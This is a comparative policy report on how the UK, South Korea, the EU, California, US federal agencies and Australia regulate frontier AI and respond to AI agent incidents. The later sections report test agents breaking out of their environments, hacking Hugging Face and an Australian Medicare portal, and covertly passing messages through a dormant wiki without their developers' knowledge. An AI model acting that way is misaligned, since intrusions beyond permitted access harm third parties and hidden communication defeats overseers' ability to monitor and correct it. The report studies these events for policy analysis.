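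The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how banks, insurers and other financial firms treat their customers. In 2025 it decided not to write separate rules for AI, because its rulebook already sets duties towards customers and makes senior managers answerable for what their firms do. It also started a programme in which firms test AI in live markets with the regulator's help.

Medical AI faces stricter control, as in Japan, because the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats diagnostic software as a medical device. In 2025 the agency admitted a second group of products to its AI Airlock, a supervised trial that helps the agency decide what evidence to require for such software. The group includes software that takes notes during medical consultations.

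Ofcom, the communications regulator, has taken the most forceful action of the three. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into the social network X under the Online Safety Act, over the sexualised images of real people made with Grok that also led to Japan's inquiry. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, ask a court to have the service blocked. But Parliament wrote the Act mainly for services where people share or search for content, so it applied more clearly to X, where users posted the images, than to the separate Grok app, where someone can make an image without sharing it.

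All three regulators deal with uses of AI in fields that Parliament had already regulated. As in Japan, that leaves nobody in charge of a general model that is very good at hacking until somebody uses it. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) also reports that critics worry loose coordination between regulators makes oversight inconsistent.

In 2024 a parliamentary committee supported working through existing regulators but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if any of them lacked the necessary powers, according to Professional Security's *MPs on AI*. It also worried that the regulators had too little money compared with the developers. Regulators also have the task of helping industry, which can conflict with enforcement. In July 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, proposed giving innovators temporary relief from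 parts of data protection law, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

### The institute's access

The government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It has more than 100 technical specialists, and the October 2026 budget gave it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Its scientists measure what AI models can do and try to get around their safeguards.

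OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give the institute early access under voluntary agreements, much as American developers do with CAISI. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the United Kingdom was the only country outside the United States that could examine almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

That access also depends on the US government. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining such models before British testing resumed in October. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that ministers had worked with the companies and the US government to "retain" access, and that the institute was now testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. His wording suggests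 that Britain never lost access, while the magazine describes an interruption. On either account, a developer's willingness to cooperate was not enough, because the US government could object.

The institute publishes reports on individual models and a broader *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, said the first edition offered the strongest public evidence yet from any government body of how quickly AI was advancing (the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). The institute also advises ministers directly. In a letter that Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited on 30 November, it warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global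 action*).

Even so, the institute is not a regulator. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will get access before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that a company will act if the institute judges a model to be more dangerous than the company does.

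### A test result with no power behind it

On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, could break into a well-defended simulated company network without human help (AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026)). Several British authorities could lawfully respond to this finding, but none had a clear power to make OpenAI withhold or withdraw the models because of it.

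| Who | What they can do |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Publish the result and ask OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards |
| National Cyber Security Centre | Advise organisations on their defences |
| Financial regulators | Require banks to fix weak systems |
| Information Commissioner's Office | Fine an organisation that fails to protect personal data |
| Police and prosecutors | Charge someone who uses a model to break into computers |
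| Ministers | Ask OpenAI to hold a model back, or stop buying it for government |

The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience, take outdated systems offline and treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The advice is useful, but it leaves the work to the organisations that could be attacked.

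Two older laws come closer to regulating AI developers. The Treasury can designate a technology supplier as critical to the financial system, which lets financial regulators set rules for the services it sells to banks. If the supplier sold banks an AI model, the rules would not cover the same model when a hospital or a member of the public used it. The Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply a tool in the belief that someone is likely to use it for hacking. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company held that belief if it sold a general model with safeguards against such use.

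Ministers can only try to persuade developers. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan told them not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. OpenAI had decided not to release a system for that reason in September, but it was applying its own standard.

The result alone would not have justified a ban, because the public versions of the models have safeguards that the institute's test versions lacked. An official with power to stop a release would also need to know how reliably those safeguards work. No official is currently required to reach a conclusion about that, and OpenAI does not have to wait for one before releasing a model.

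### The promised frontier bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The new government set out its programme in the King's Speech that July and said it would seek to establish suitable legislation. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said Labour would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory. The campaign group ControlAI notes that the government also promised to turn the institute from an advisory body into a statutory one.

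No such bill appeared under Prime Minister Keir Starmer. Burnham replaced him in July 2026, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress on one by September. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced his own bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI able to cause serious damage to the country's security. Without government support, it has little chance of becoming law.

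The government has taken a firmer public position on regulation but has not committed to a particular bill. Narayan said in August that he would look at regulation if the voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public, and in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". On 30 November, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027.

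The closest UK equivalent to legislation on frontier AI is an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly protects essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. After AI agents broke out of company tests in the summer, Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments on statutory powers for the institute. Lord Birt proposed a single regulator for cyber resilience, which the government rejected, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment on AI incidents.

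Accounts of that amendment differ on how broad its powers are. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products and make them run tests themselves, with sanctions for those that refuse. A developer could be covered as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower power to gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister replied that he might have to write to her.

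Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the purpose as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, which is closer to Miller's account. But the government plans further regulations after consulting industry, which could determine how far the power extends. Even the inspections and tests that Smith describes would not amount to a general licence for releasing models. The bill had not become law by 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026).

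### Waiting for a law

The government is waiting mainly because cooperation already gives Britain access that almost no other country has. Narayan has said he cares about keeping the public safe and doesn't want to obsess over the mechanism. Ministers are also trying to make Britain Europe's leading destination for AI investment, and a demanding law might send companies elsewhere.

The government also opposes an emergency shutdown power. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed one as a last resort because the government lacked clear authority to order a shutdown. A spokesperson replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model there would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere (LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026)).

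That reply is right about a hacker abroad, but a domestic power could still protect a British hospital from an unreliable agent running on its own systems. The reply also doesn't apply to milder powers. Parliament could require developers to report incidents or to give the institute's testers access, without giving anyone the power to switch systems off.

Smith raises a practical drawback of regulation, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain depends on foreign models, including for finding flaws before attackers do, so delays could weaken its defences. The figures are a poor argument against a frontier law in particular, though, because Britain had no such law when those 7% of releases were delayed or withheld.

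Critics object that the government has asked people to wait without saying what would end the wait. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told ITPro that the October announcements contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She said that even the incident reporting under consideration might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack.

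The committee of MPs reached a similar view in November. Developers had assured it that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they used different safety thresholds and judged their own compliance. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Under its proposal, as described in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and the institute would supply technical evidence. A new regulator could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training, prohibit releases and suspend services.

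Supporters of legislation disagree about whether the testing institute should hold such powers. ControlAI proposed in 2025 that it should become the regulator, which would give enforcement to the people who understand the tests. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* had argued in 2024 for a narrow frontier law but against this role, because it would threaten the testing institute's standing as a trusted technical body. The committee's separate regulator would address that concern better. Developers might still share less with the testing institute once its findings could lead to a ban, so a law would probably also need to make access compulsory.

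Even if Parliament made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, Britain would still depend on the US government for access to American models. The requirement would give developers that wanted British customers a reason to comply. But if the US government again forbade American companies to show their models to foreign testers, a developer could obey both governments only by keeping its model off the British market.

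## A risk-tier statute run by one ministry in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it attaches extra duties to AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring and lending. But the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which enforces the Act, is also responsible for building up the country's AI industry. The Act covers both jobs, with a chapter on start-ups, data centres and overseas expansion just before the one on companies' duties (KLRI 2025, official English translation).

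### High-impact uses, labels and the largest models

The Act calls an AI system "high-impact" if it could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in a listed area. The translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) names ten:

- energy supply
- drinking water production
- health care systems
- medical devices
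- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations and arrests
- evaluations with a major effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan decisions
- transport vehicles, facilities and systems
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checking who qualifies for something
- assessment of pupils up to secondary school

The government can add areas by presidential decree, without a new statute. Its first draft of the enforcement decree added none, according to *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* (Min, 2025). The Act has no tier of banned practices, although civil society groups had asked for one.

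| Kind of AI | Main duties |
|---|---|
| High-impact systems | Plan how to manage risks and explain results, protect users, provide supervision and keep documents |
| Generative AI | Tell users that the service runs on AI, and label what it produces |
| Models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP | Manage safety risks throughout the model's life and send the results to the ministry |

Under the draft decree, providers of high-impact AI must also publish their main safety measures, except for trade secrets, Asia Business Daily reported. The Act provides for an assessment of a system's effects on people. High-impact systems that have undergone this assessment get priority, according to the law firm Shin & Kim.

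The labelling duty falls on the business that offers the AI service to its final users, including foreign companies such as Google and OpenAI. Deepfakes that people could mistake for real images, video or audio need a clear notice. For other output, the provider may put the label in metadata, which only software can read, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. A company that only uses AI to make its own content has no labelling duty. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) classes someone who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora as a user, for example. If an individual spreads an illegal deepfake, the authorities rely on older laws on online content and sexual violence.

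South Korea's computing threshold for the largest models is ten times the EU's. The ministry also considers a model's design goals and level of risk, and in January it said that practically no model in Korea or abroad yet qualified (SBS's *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"* (2026)). Vice-minister Ryu Je-myung described the duty as preparation for the sudden arrival of superintelligent AI (ZDNet Korea's *글로벌진출 위해 AI신뢰 갖춰야* (2026)). The ministry's claim that practically no model qualifies is doubtful for American models, because Schwab and colleagues use the same computing threshold to identify countries without a frontier developer and treat the United States as having one.

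Foreign companies must appoint a local representative if they exceed 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in worldwide revenue, 10 billion won in Korean sales, or a million daily users in Korea. The rule covered OpenAI and Google in January, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026).

### Asking the ministry for a ruling

Under Article 33, a company must check whether its AI is high-impact before offering a product. If it is unsure, it may ask the minister to confirm, and the minister may consult a committee of experts. The draft decree gave the ministry 30 days to answer. Courts would settle any dispute, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. Because asking is optional, classification starts with the provider, as it does for most systems in the EU, but a Korean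 company can get an official answer before launch.

The ministry also decides how to interpret the list, and has interpreted it narrowly. In January it said a system is high-impact only if no human intervenes in its decisions. Under that interpretation, the category covered little more than vehicles that can operate without a human driver (Level 4 and above).

The European Commission's draft guidelines treat a tool that ranks job applicants as high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice. The same tool would not be high-impact under the Korean ministry's January interpretation of the Act, even though the Act names hiring, and the ministry did not need an amendment to reach this result.

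Ten months later, companies were still unsure what counted as high-impact AI. At a seminar on 16 November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won said that classification is harder when an employee consults an AI score, because someone must work out how much the score affected the decision. Kang also asked whether the list covers setting insurance premiums, automated investing and personnel decisions other than hiring, according to ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026).

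A bank that builds its own AI to assess loans could also argue that the Act's duties do not apply to it, because they fall on businesses that "provide" AI, while the bank provides loans and only uses the AI internally. It might then decide it need not tell applicants about the AI, and applicants who do not know about it can hardly challenge its assessment. Kang said the Act should rule this argument out, but did not say that the bank would be right. The Federation of Korean Industries, by contrast, objects that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as services for customers, and it has proposed 19 changes to the Act, according to Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026).

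The Act may do little for the person an AI system judges, even when the system clearly falls under it. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, shows that most of the duties protect "users", and that the ministry's rules count a business that deploys someone else's AI as a user. If an employer buys a high-impact hiring tool, the developer must inform and protect the employer, who already knows that it bought AI. The job applicant benefits directly only from the impact assessment. Park attributes this partly to careless drafting and partly to the ministry's wish to ease the burden on businesses that deploy AI.

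### Orders, small fines and a year without either

The minister can open an investigation after learning of a possible breach or receiving a complaint. The ministry can then order the company to correct the breach or suspend the conduct. The Act has no criminal penalties for companies that break these duties, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. For a company at the revenue threshold for foreign firms, that is 0.003% of annual revenue.

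The Korea Herald reports that the ministry would fine a company only for ignoring an order. Min suggests that it could also fine a company for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI or failing to appoint a local representative. On either account, a large company could defy the ministry at little direct cost. Its main reasons to obey would be its reputation and its need for good relations with the government.

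So far the ministry has held back even these powers. It promised a grace period of at least a year without investigations or sanctions, which it may extend depending on international standards and market conditions. Companies can take their questions to a support desk. The first year therefore offers no enforcement cases to show how strict the ministry will be.

Like the EU's law, the Act excludes defence and national security. The presidential AI committee decided on 6 November to seek a separate law for those fields, according to 김's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (2026).

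### The bodies around the ministry

The National AI Strategy Committee, which the president chairs, brings together ministers and outside experts. It coordinates policy and doesn't rule on individual systems, but it can redirect the ministry. In its action plan, finished in February 2026, it told the ministry to fix the Act. In November the committee adopted a framework for all AI legislation (박, 2026, *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*). Under this framework, ministries should amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones.

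The committee is unlikely to defend stricter rules. The government added "Strategy" to the committee's name in 2025, which Min interprets as a shift from oversight to economic growth.

The Personal Information Protection Commission still regulates personal data, and the Fair Trade Commission still regulates competition, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Min, a privacy lawyer, considers data protection law the only Korean law with enough force to control AI. That law could apply to a bank that mishandles applicants' data, but it would do little about a model whose dangers are unrelated to personal data.

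The Act also gives a legal basis to an AI Safety Institute, which is to assess safety and trustworthiness. The science minister is responsible for running it. If the institute found a Korean model dangerous, its report would go to the ministry that is also trying to help Korean developers succeed.

### Promoting an industry and policing it

The Korean and European laws both sort AI by use, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what difference the enforcer makes. That effect is hard to isolate because Korea also set lower fines and a higher computing threshold, and has large internet companies of its own to protect. Park cites an estimate that Naver had 63% of the Korean search market in 2025, compared with 30% for Google.

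Officials who answer for an industry's growth may hesitate to restrict it, and the ministry's own statements support this worry. Just before the Act took effect, the ministry promised a "principle of minimal regulation", according to KBS World's *ICT Ministry Pledges to Implement AI Framework Act*. Min quotes ministry documents that describe the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Ryu said the government would make sure Korea was never the first country to apply a given rule, so the timing of Korean safeguards depends partly on what competitors' governments do.

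The delay is weak evidence that putting a science ministry in charge made a difference, since the EU also postponed its high-risk duties without one in charge. The ministry's narrow reading of "high-impact" is stronger evidence, because nothing required it to exclude every system with a human in the loop.

Park finds a different motive in the Act's history. Responsibility for AI went to the part of the ministry that descends from Korea's telecoms regulator, which had already extended its authority from carriers to internet services and platforms. He argues that the ministry chose one law for every sector partly to win this new field from rival agencies. Officials also told him informally that they mainly wanted a legal basis for supporting industry, and accepted regulation to gain the support of civil society groups and progressive lawmakers. If so, combining industry support with regulation,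 which now weakens enforcement, also helped get the duties enacted. Park is a scholar who also took part in the policymaking. He advised the ministry against the European model in 2021, and a group he chaired produced the draft that became the prototype for the presidential committee's instruction to amend the Act.

In defence, Ryu argues that safety and growth need not conflict. Korean companies will need to show that their AI is trustworthy to sell it abroad, whatever the law at home requires, so helping them do this serves both of the ministry's jobs. The argument is most convincing for safeguards that foreign customers demand, and less so for those that protect people those customers are unlikely to ask about, such as a rejected loan applicant in Seoul.

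A single ministry should also know the technology and be able to act quickly. The ministry estimated that Korea had about 2,500 AI companies and that about 1,800 of them fell under the Act. It released its draft decree more than two months late, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, but the final decree and guidelines were ready when the Act took effect. The European Commission missed the deadline for its own guidelines. Companies in Korea also have one office to ask about doubtful cases, whereas in the EU two national authorities could give them different answers.

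Speed is a real advantage, but the ministry's expertise has limits. It knows AI developers and telecoms companies well, while the financial regulator has more people who know lending and can judge whether a credit score treats borrowers fairly. Quick guidance has also failed to settle the doubtful cases, as Kang's examples show.

The ministry faces limited scrutiny from the National Assembly. The committee that oversees the ministry also handles broadcasting, one of the most contested subjects in Korean politics. Park counts 11 former journalists and three people with a background in science or technology among its 20 members. When lawmakers approved the AI bill in December 2024, a committee chairman compared passing it to driving off with the passenger doors open and admitted that the bill was unfinished.

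### Repairs in the first year

The repairs began almost at once. In March 2026 the ministry set up a study group of more than 40 experts from academia, industry and civil society, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘AI 기본법 제도개선 연구반’ 출범* (2026). It gave the group five examples of possible amendments, which ZDNet Korea's *시행 두 달만 재정비 나선 AI기본법* (2026) lists:

- define "deployers" as a separate group
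- limit the deepfake rules to depictions of people
- replace the computing threshold with a test of actual risk
- narrow the high-impact category and register its systems in a government database
- publish impact assessments of AI in the public sector

A test of actual risk would give the ministry more discretion than a fixed number does.

The changes that have become law mostly promote AI. Since 21 July, public bodies have had to consider AI products first when they buy, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026), and the ministry has had to plan for people who struggle to use AI. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) notes that the proposed decree included job seekers and farmers in this group. An amendment passed in October requires government-funded projects that build training data to share the data through a public hub, according to Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026).

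Stricter proposals were still bills in August. One from Kim Sung-won, a conservative lawmaker, would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. The present Act leaves such models almost entirely to their developers. Another bill would require companies to set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do, and a third would add decisions about workers' tasks and placement to the high-impact list, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*.

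## One set of AI agent incidents before several authorities

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had got into other organisations' computer systems. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little human direction. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic made its first disclosure, which concerned three organisations, on 30 July, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

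An OpenAI agent had also reached an Australian government portal in June that reports statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government about the intrusion only months later, White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. Several authorities therefore faced much the same problem within a few months, with very different powers to deal with it.

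### The European Commission's questions

On 31 July, European Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly, according to The Indian Express. The officials could not yet demand anything more because the Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, had complained that Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack "has been silence", according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

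The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, under Article 91 of the AI Act, on 24 August (Wright, 2026, *AI Round-Up*). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on the letters on 26 August. The 29 August date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen published that weekend. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

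The Commission sent the safety questions only to selected developers of the most advanced models. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), it asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. In October Virkkunen said the questions also covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

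The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's (2026) summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient. It is unclear whether the two companies were among the August recipients. Virkkunen had said that the Commission left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them, and OpenAI and Anthropic had been talking to officials since July.

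On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel about models escaping their developers' control. In November, more than three months after the first briefings, the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

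One reason is that it depends on developers to report serious incidents. Article 55 requires developers to do so without undue delay. Under the code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, a company has five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen days to report an incident that seriously harms people's health or rights, or damages property or the environment. The Commission has admitted that OpenAI nevertheless failed to report an incident in May that affected RubyGems, a library of software packages (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

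A developer also can't report what it hasn't noticed. OpenAI's agents passed messages to one another through a dormant German wiki for two months, and outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI sent the Commission a report on the case, but the Commission would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. It is doubtful that either of the code's deadlines applied, because the agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm.

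Organisations that agents break into have no obvious way to fill this gap if they have no business relationship with the model's provider. The AI Office's public complaints tool does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, as Help Net Security explains. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider through a separate channel, and the whistleblower tool is for people who work with a provider.

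### Whether the AI Act covers a model in testing

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model it had never released. If the exclusion applies to that model, the Commission may have no authority over it, regardless of how much damage the model did.

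Four members of the European Parliament take the narrow view, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act. They argue that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The Next Web also reads Article 55 as applying only once a developer has placed a model on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing a product on the market and putting it into service. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to an unreleased model.

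The Commission rejects the narrow view and says the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk begin with a model's large pre-training run and last until its retirement. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission can enforce the law against any provider "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. On this view, an agent that attacks a European company from a laboratory in California has already had the kind of effect the Act is meant to prevent.

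The Act's notification rule supports the Commission, because it applies while a company is still developing a model. It would be odd if a company had to report a model in training but had no duty to stop it from attacking anyone until launch. But the notification rule explicitly covers unfinished models, while the Commission has to infer that other duties start equally early. Its position is easier to defend where a released model took part. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI was testing two models when the attack happened, one of them unreleased. The exclusion for work before release would be a poor defence for the other model.

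Even if the Commission is right about the law, some of its remedies would achieve little. Withdrawing a model from the EU market has no effect if the model was never on it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, adds that a provider can say it has fixed the problem, or has shut down the model and now uses a different one. He wants officials to check whether companies are keeping their promises in the code of practice, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident. He also suggests officials clarify which safeguards they could require, such as restricting a model's internet access until the company has solved a safety problem. Such safeguards would address how companies test models, where these incidents began.

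Under either reading, it is unclear who compensates a hacked company. The EU shelved plans for AI liability rules that would have made it easier to hold providers accountable for harm. According to Gori, a manufacturer can argue under the Product Liability Directive that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether that argument should be enough for an AI developer, or whether officials should examine what the company did to prevent the loss of control.

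Only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act covers, and a case would have to reach it first. By early December the Commission had announced no fine, model evaluation or corrective measure over the incidents, so OpenAI and Anthropic had no such decision to challenge. An unnamed EU official admitted to AFP that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on American technology.

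### California's lawsuit

American states began questioning OpenAI in August, when a coalition of 15 demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served the company with an investigative subpoena in October and sued it in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

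IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* sets out two claims:

- **Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and let agents into other organisations' systems without authorisation.
- **Public nuisance.** A public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

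Both claims rest on existing law. The state could in principle cite a breach of its frontier AI act as an "unlawful" practice, but the act is a poor fit for the Hugging Face attack because it counts a loss of control as an incident only if somebody is hurt or killed as a result.

Existing law also offers a more useful remedy than the frontier act, which allows larger fines but gives officials no power to change how a company tests its models. Under existing law, a judge could order OpenAI to change its testing. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, the state wants OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

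The fines would matter much less. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and it has named two OpenAI entities. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. If a court counted 80 violations by each entity, the total would be $400,000, although the state may argue for a much higher count.

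The misleading-statements claim looks easier to prove than the public nuisance claim. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. A court can compare those assurances with the company's records. To prove a public nuisance, the state has to show a danger to the wider public, but most of the known intrusions affected particular organisations. The state argues that OpenAI endangered the public by testing its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

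OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published, its stronger safeguards and its work with Bonta's office. The objection has some merit, because Anthropic and Google have disclosed similar incidents, but it does not address the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own controls.

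No court has ruled on either claim. California's claims concern what OpenAI did and told the public, so they do not depend on whether the company had released the model, a dispute that complicates the EU's position.

### What federal agencies could do

The US had no federal law written for an agent that escapes during a test. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, can't demand answers from developers. The Federal Trade Commission could investigate misleading safety claims under consumer law, much as California did. Federal prosecutors can charge people who break into computers, but they normally have to prove intent, which would be hard if no employee told the agents to attack. Commerce could have restricted foreigners' access to the models, as it did with Fable 5 in June, but that would not have stopped American staff from running the same tests.

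By 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of Congress from both parties had proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models. The department could use this power only if it learned of an incident in time, and OpenAI did not disclose the attack publicly until it was over. The shutdown power would therefore need to come with a duty to report incidents.

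The bill had not become law by early December, and no federal agency is known to have fined OpenAI or Anthropic over the incidents or ordered either company to change its testing. The September White House accord leaves it to the companies and their auditors to check for such intrusions.

### Australia's review and planned regulator

Australia had no AI statute and relied on existing privacy, consumer and criminal law, along with voluntary guidance, so OpenAI had no AI-specific duty to tell the government that an agent had entered the Medicare portal. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the effect on government systems was minor but called the intrusion and the delay in reporting it "completely unacceptable".

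The government began a rapid review in September, led by the Prime Minister's department, and released the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes several, including proposals that the government consider making developers report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents within a fixed time, and consider reforming criminal law for cases of serious misconduct. The government accepted the recommendations and said it had started work on them.

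On the same day it announced that it would legislate six duties for "frontier AI" companies that want to operate in Australia:

1. Maintain security controls throughout development and deployment.
2. Identify and manage serious risks from their models.
3. Allow independent evaluation of the models.
4. Notify the government of incidents rapidly.
5. Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks.
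6. Respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and Australia's AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. British MPs proposed a similar split in November, with one body to test and another to enforce. The security duty explicitly covers development, so Australia could avoid the EU's argument about models in testing if the final law keeps that wording. None of the six duties requires a company to get approval before releasing a model.

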